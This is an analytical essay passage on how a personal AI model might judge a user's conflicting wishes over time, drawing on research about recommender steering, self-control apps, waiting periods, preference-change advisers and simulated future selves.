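Within one person's life, present bias makes false actions less attractive. If Alice wants to convince her assistant that she loves burgers more than she does, she has to eat extra burgers now to get a more indulgent assistant later. She bears the downside immediately and discounts the later gain by a factor of β, so her own action needs a weight of only βM instead of M. Present bias weakened the charge on Nadia because that charge came after the gain.

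But the main problem is that even an honest action can mislead the assistant about what Alice wants over time. When she orders a burger because she wants one, her order accurately shows what she wants at that moment, but it is weak evidence of what she will want next month. An assistant that trusts actions more than words will learn mostly from selves who had the chance to act, and many of those will have been tempted. The Alice who made the health request wasn't hungry and had nothing to eat or refuse. She gave up nothing by making that request, so the assistant would give it little weight. After a year of Friday takeaways, the assistant would weigh fifty orders against that one request.

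The rule therefore comes close to "always obey the latest instruction", even though nobody has lied. It also favours the wishes that are easiest to act on. Someone who buys cigarettes every day and wants to stop has few ways to show that wish through action, because not buying cigarettes leaves no trace unless the assistant keeps a log.

An assistant could correct for this by also counting what people pay to restrain themselves. Schelling's paying extra for a hotel room without a television would then count as an action by the self who wants to sleep. Such actions are costly and come from the planning self, but they may not show a clear wish. *Who Chooses Commitment?* reports on people offered contracts to go to the gym more often, or to go less often. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. Whether people signed had little to do with how inconsistent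 they were, or thought they were. An assistant that treated each contract as evidence of a considered wish would conclude that many of these people wanted to exercise both more and less.

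## Checking the present self's word against other evidence

An assistant can check what Alice says tonight against what she said last month, what she says tomorrow and what a model predicts she will say later. Whether this is worth doing depends partly on how often people strategically shape what they tell such systems. Most of the evidence comes from recommendation algorithms, which also choose for people by learning from their past behaviour.

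### Whether people steer the systems that serve them

Researchers have disagreed about how strategically users behave. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users would mostly pick the option they liked best, and that any strategic behaviour would be limited. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested the question on a music player they had built.

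Researchers recruited 750 people and analysed the data of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The researchers told half the people that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some people that the system would now rely more on likes and dislikes, others that it would rely more on listening time, and the rest nothing. The songs were random throughout, so any differences between the groups came from what people believed about the system.

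A one-sentence explanation changed what people told the system. People who had heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds.

Someone who clicks "like" more often because the system counts likes isn't necessarily lying, since they may mean every click. Clearer cases of false reports came from a survey after the experiment, in which Cen and colleagues asked people whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. One person had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, to get more punk. Others said they held back likes from songs they enjoyed, to avoid a stream of similar ones. About 47% of the answers described deliberate steering, but this figure is rough. The researchers had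 ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them.

Steering can also be harmless. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a stylised example in which a user avoids clicking on some comedy videos they enjoy, because the clicks would worsen their later recommendations. Both the user and the platform end up better off. One of Cen and colleagues' participants gave a reason that directly concerns a later self: "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow." An assistant that treated every strategic report as an attack would misjudge this person.

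The experiment doesn't show how often people would do what Alice did. Cen and colleagues set aside conflicts within a person, such as wanting junk now and something better later. Their participants were trying to get good songs for themselves a few minutes later, so they had no reason to work against their later selves. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which participants have such a reason.

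*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a conflict within a person, though only in theory. In its model, a reflective part of the user decides whether to start a video, and an impulsive part decides how long to keep watching. The app tries to maximise viewing time. Suppose a burger video holds Alice for 30 minutes and a cooking lesson holds her for 10, although she values the lesson more. If she always presses play, the app has no reason to offer lessons. To get lessons, she has to start fewer than a third of the burger videos, so that offering one yields less than 10 minutes of viewing on average.

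Each time she refuses a video, she misses something she would have somewhat enjoyed, so steering is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan over less than a critical horizon end up serving the app's goal instead of their own. This suggests that steering is hardest for people with a strong present bias, who need it most. A small costly signal, such as a button that does nothing for the user except show that she didn't really want the video, can shorten the critical horizon a good deal.

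### What self-control tools have found

Self-control apps face Alice's problem on a small scale, because people set a limit and later want to exceed it. Apple's Screen Time lets them tap "Ignore Limit", while the desktop program Freedom blocks websites with no override. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) report in *SwitchTube* that people easily get around weak limits, but often become frustrated with strong ones and abandon the tool.

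HabitLab, an earlier tool, tested interventions of varying difficulty. Lukoff and colleagues report that its users tended to start with hard ones and drift towards easier ones, but kept hoping to go back. Those hopes were probably sincere, since users who could choose easier settings had little reason to mislead the tool about their plans. If so, their forecasts were honest but mistaken. If a user said "I'll go back to the strict limit next week", an assistant would be wrong to call it a lie or to plan around it.

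Lukoff and colleagues tested a middle course with 46 Americans who wanted to change how they used YouTube. Each person used three versions of a video app for one week each. Explore showed endless recommendations and played the next video automatically. Focus opened with a search bar and hid recommendations by default. Switch let people move between the two at any time. When they left the app, people sometimes received a prompt to rate that session from 1 to 7.

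| Median result | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Switch, the version that was easiest to escape, got the best ratings, though its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Everyone also used it last, so practice may have improved its ratings. The recommendations weren't personal, which probably made Explore less tempting than the real YouTube. Lukoff and colleagues think Switch worked because it kept distractions out of sight at the start, when people are most easily distracted. For Alice, an equivalent assistant might not mention tonight's burger offers unless she asks.

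Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, added a language model to this kind of tool. The user types in an intention, such as studying, and answers up to two questions that make it more precise. Every two seconds, the model compares the screen with the intention and sends a dismissible notification if they don't match. Over three weeks, 22 people spent 10.4% of their time off task with this assistant, compared with 16.6% with simple reminders. A language model also estimated these shares, so its mistakes affect the result. The assistant learns when people correct it for wrongly flagging a distraction. This makes it more accurate with honest users, but someone who wants to watch football could use false corrections to teach it to count football as research.

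### Waiting and asking again

If Alice asks to drop her health request while she's hungry, the assistant can wait a while and ask again to filter out passing wishes. Suppose 70 of every 100 such requests come from a craving and 30 from a real change of mind. If a fifth of the cravings and nine-tenths of the changes of mind survive the wait, Alice confirms 14 requests that came from cravings and 27 that came from changes of mind. About two in three confirmed requests then reflect a real change of mind, up from three in ten before the wait. The assistant doesn't have to work out whether she was lying or mistaken the first time, because her later self says whether she still wants to drop the health request.

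If Alice makes a request at dinner time and the assistant asks her about it again exactly 24 hours later, she is hungry both times. Asking after breakfast would be a better check.

People can get around a waiting period by starting it early. Omar could ask every Monday for permission to exceed his gaming cap, confirm it on Tuesday and save it for the weekend. His Tuesday self isn't tempted, but he may still confirm because he sees no harm in keeping the option open. Some people in the SwitchTube study liked being able to switch modes even if they never did. The assistant could make permissions expire within hours, though that would also inconvenience people who plan ahead honestly.

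Emergencies need an exception to the delay, because Nadia can't wait until Thursday to pay for a boiler that broke on Tuesday. But a self who wants to avoid the wait can then claim an emergency. If the assistant has only her word for it, it again needs something like the fixed limit on claimed urgency, and the delay adds protection only for requests that go beyond that limit.

The pattern in HabitLab suggests making people wait when they loosen a rule but not when they tighten it. That helps with ordinary temptation, but it also lets someone in a severe mood on New Year's Day impose a limit that every later self must wait to relax. The savers John studied often chose commitments they couldn't keep. Making people wait to tighten a rule as well seems safer, at least when the rule is strict.

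The assistant must also decide in advance how many times it will ask. If it keeps asking "are you sure?" until Alice says no, it gets the answer it was looking for. Alice can likewise get the answer she wants if she can repeat her request until the assistant happens to check when she is in the right mood.

### Comparing a claim with the record

A record of past forecasts can correct a new one. Suppose Alice has said on 20 Fridays that she'd be glad the next day to have eaten a burger, and she was glad six times. When she says it again, the assistant should put the chance at roughly 30%, whatever she says about tonight. This works equally well whether she is lying or sincerely bad at predicting her own feelings.

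A change of values is harder to check because it may happen only once. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers an AI adviser that keeps separate models of the user as they are and the person they want to become. A lapsed vegetarian who had hoped to return to the diet asks whether to eat meat offered by a generous host. The adviser bases its answer on that hope, and the user says it doesn't describe them. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser's model may be wrong, the user's values may have changed, or the user may be denying a value they still hold, out of weakness or poor self-knowledge.

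Someone who says they *never* held the value is suggesting the first explanation, and someone who says they *no longer* hold it is suggesting the second. An insincere or mistaken user can say either. Lang therefore proposes that the adviser ask for reasons, and require more support for a change that is abrupt, large and poorly explained than for one that is small and clearly motivated. The user has to prove only that the change has happened, not that the new value is better. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the adviser should leave its models as they are and gather more evidence.

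Alice could exploit each part of this. If abrupt changes attract questions, she can raise her rating of burgers by half a point a month, from 4 to 8 in eight months. If the adviser wants reasons, she can learn which ones it accepts, and a fluent talker will do better than someone who is honest but inarticulate. Lang admits that his approach needs more work for people with little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussion. The record shows only whether she has been consistent, so if she has rated every dinner 10 since she signed up, a 10 tonight will fit it.

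Lang also suggests looking at how the user feels. Feeling that they have betrayed themselves suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. But he notes that these feelings can mislead. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although he was right to help him. An assistant that took guilt as proof of weakness would have advised him to turn Jim in.

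### Asking each self in its own time

The best way to learn what next month's Alice thinks is to ask her next month. Her answer comes too late for tonight's dinner, but it can correct the forecast for the next one. Asking her catches false forecasts in a way that the record of her behaviour can't. In SwitchTube, for example, people felt that Focus fitted their goals better than Explore, and some explained that the time was better spent. The minutes alone would have made Focus look like a failure, because people spent more time in it than in Explore and many of them wanted to spend less time on YouTube.

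How the assistant asks affects which selves it hears from. Lukoff and colleagues' prompt appeared only when someone left the app, disappeared after a minute and didn't return for an hour after an answer. A person who watched for three hours without a break could answer only once, while someone who watched for ten minutes in the morning and ten in the evening could answer twice. That was reasonable for comparing three apps, but an assistant that counted each answer equally would give too little weight to the longest sessions. People can also dismiss questions they don't want to answer. If Omar ignores the prompt after every late night of gaming, the assistant will learn mainly from his good evenings. If it treated silence as a bad sign, it would mistake busy people for unhappy ones.

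Later selves can misreport too. Once Alice knows that her Saturday rating decides next Friday's dinner, her Saturday self can call the burger a disaster when it was only disappointing, so that next Friday's self gets salad. Asking each self in turn gives each one a vote, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to all of them. The assistant could instead use the ratings only to measure how accurate Alice's forecasts are, but if they have any effect on the next choice, her Saturday self still has some reason to distort them.

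Later answers also cover only the option the person chose. Alice can say how she feels about the burger she ate, but there is no Alice who had the salad to ask. Over many Fridays, the assistant can compare burger weeks with salad weeks. For Nadia's house or Aneri's career, though, it gets one answer, years later, from a self the decision helped shape.

### Predicting the later self

For a decision like that, an assistant might have a model stand in for the later self. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tried this with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as two careers. The system aged a photo of the participant by 30 years, cloned their voice, and had a language model speak as the person who had taken one of the paths. People in four groups talked with one or more of these future selves for about 7 to 10 minutes,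 while a fifth group thought the decision over without one.

Of the 38 people who met only a future self who had chosen their first option, 7 moved towards that option, compared with 3 of 37 in the comparison group. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.068). When people met a future self for each option, 13 of 38 changed their minds, compared with 4 of 37. When the system added a third option of its own, 8 of 40 people chose it, although they hadn't thought of it before the conversation.

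These numbers show that simulated selves influence people, but not that the simulations are accurate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call them simulations, not prophecies. The simulations would be nearly useless as evidence against a present self's claims, because the system deliberately imagines each path turning out well. If Alice said she'd be glad of the burger, a simulated Alice built this way would agree. The system also learns about the person from a questionnaire that the present self fills in, so a present self who wanted a particular answer could slant the responses to get it.

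People need help with forecasts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research on projection bias, as well as research showing that people overestimate how long they will feel pleased by success or hurt by setbacks. In their own study, people who only thought about the decision came to feel about as connected to their future selves as those who had met an avatar. An assistant might get some of the benefit just by asking Alice to picture next month.

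To catch false forecasts, a model would have to predict real later answers and be tested on them. For example, it could predict on Friday what Alice will say on Saturday, and the assistant could track how often it was right. Nobody can run that test in time for a decision whose results take 30 years to appear.

The assistant could also learn from what other people said after similar choices. Alice would find that evidence harder to falsify, but she can influence which people the assistant matches her with. In a model by Haupt and co-authors, which Shirali summarises, users act in ways that exaggerate their differences from people with other tastes, so that the algorithm doesn't confuse them. Alice could likewise present herself as someone who never regrets dinner, and the assistant would then forecast her feelings from those of people who really don't regret it.

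### Who controls the record

All of these checks except the wait depend on stored information, so a person who can edit that information can defeat them. If Nadia deletes her original savings request, the assistant no longer gives it any weight. Telling the assistant to ignore the request would have the same effect, but it would leave both the request and the instruction on record for Nadia to reconsider later. After a deletion, nobody may know that the request existed.

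A present self that wants stricter limits can also mislead the assistant by removing evidence. On New Year's Day, Omar could delete the records showing that his last six limits on gaming each failed within two weeks, and the assistant would help him set a seventh.

The case for letting people delete things is still strong. Cen and colleagues' participants explained why they wanted that control. Some browsed privately to keep embarrassing searches from advertisers, or worried that a friend with different tastes would skew their recommendations by borrowing their phone. One had several YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't influence what YouTube recommended. Others played music they didn't like to reset the system's model of their tastes. A record that people can't correct will keep such mistakes, and may also tie them to who they used to be. Lang points out that the law lets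 people revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent because it recognizes that people change.

Another reason to let the user control the record is that the company running the assistant may have interests that conflict with hers. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by offering validation, even if that delays their progress. If a company like that controlled the record and the user couldn't delete it, the company could cite her past words to her whenever doing so suited its business.

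One compromise is to separate ordinary memories from the few instructions meant to bind a later self. The assistant would delete ordinary memories at once when asked. When Alice made her health request, it would ask whether she wanted a delay before anyone, including her, could delete it. But the delay could hurt someone who needs to remove a request quickly, for example because a controlling partner made her write it. The assistant would therefore need an exception, and Alice could claim that exception tonight too. She could also open a new account. In practice, a protected record binds only people who still partly want to be bound or who don't make the effort to get around it.

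### When the assistant doubts an honest wish

Any check that flags false claims will also flag some true ones. Choi and colleagues used recorded sessions to test how well their assistant could tell whether someone was on task, and it was right 87.8% of the time. Judging whether a person means what they say is presumably harder. But suppose a check on Nadia's claims of urgency were right 88% of the time, for true and false claims alike. If 20 of every 100 claims were false, it would flag about 18 false claims and 10 true ones, so more than a third of the flagged claims would be true. If only 5 in 100 were false, nearly three-quarters of the flagged claims would be true. An assistant should doubt people less when most of them are honest, but it can't easily find out how many are.

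An assistant's doubt can also lead honest people to exaggerate. Cen and colleagues found that people change their behaviour based on how they think a system works. If Nadia thinks the assistant discounts everything she says about money, she has a reason to exaggerate even when the boiler is broken. The assistant would then see more exaggeration and discount her claims further.

People may also believe the assistant over themselves. Lang warns that users who think an AI knows them better than they know themselves may accept false claims about their values, and that these claims can then become true. He thinks the risk is greatest for people who consult an AI constantly, or who are isolated or easily influenced. If Alice's assistant told her often enough that her cravings weren't really hers, she might come to agree without thinking about it.

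Lang proposes that the adviser argue with the user but never veto or coerce her. It may refuse to update its picture of her until she gives reasons, while the decision stays with her. That works for an adviser, but Nadia's assistant moves her money. If it keeps moving the money as before until she has argued well enough, its refusal to update is a veto in practice. To avoid this, it would have to do what she asked and record its doubts, at least when she could undo the result or when she alone would bear it.

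Some people would still do badly under all of these checks. Bill, the atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed, can't wait until tomorrow. His record contradicts him, a model trained on that record would predict that he doesn't mean it, and he may die before anyone can ask him again.
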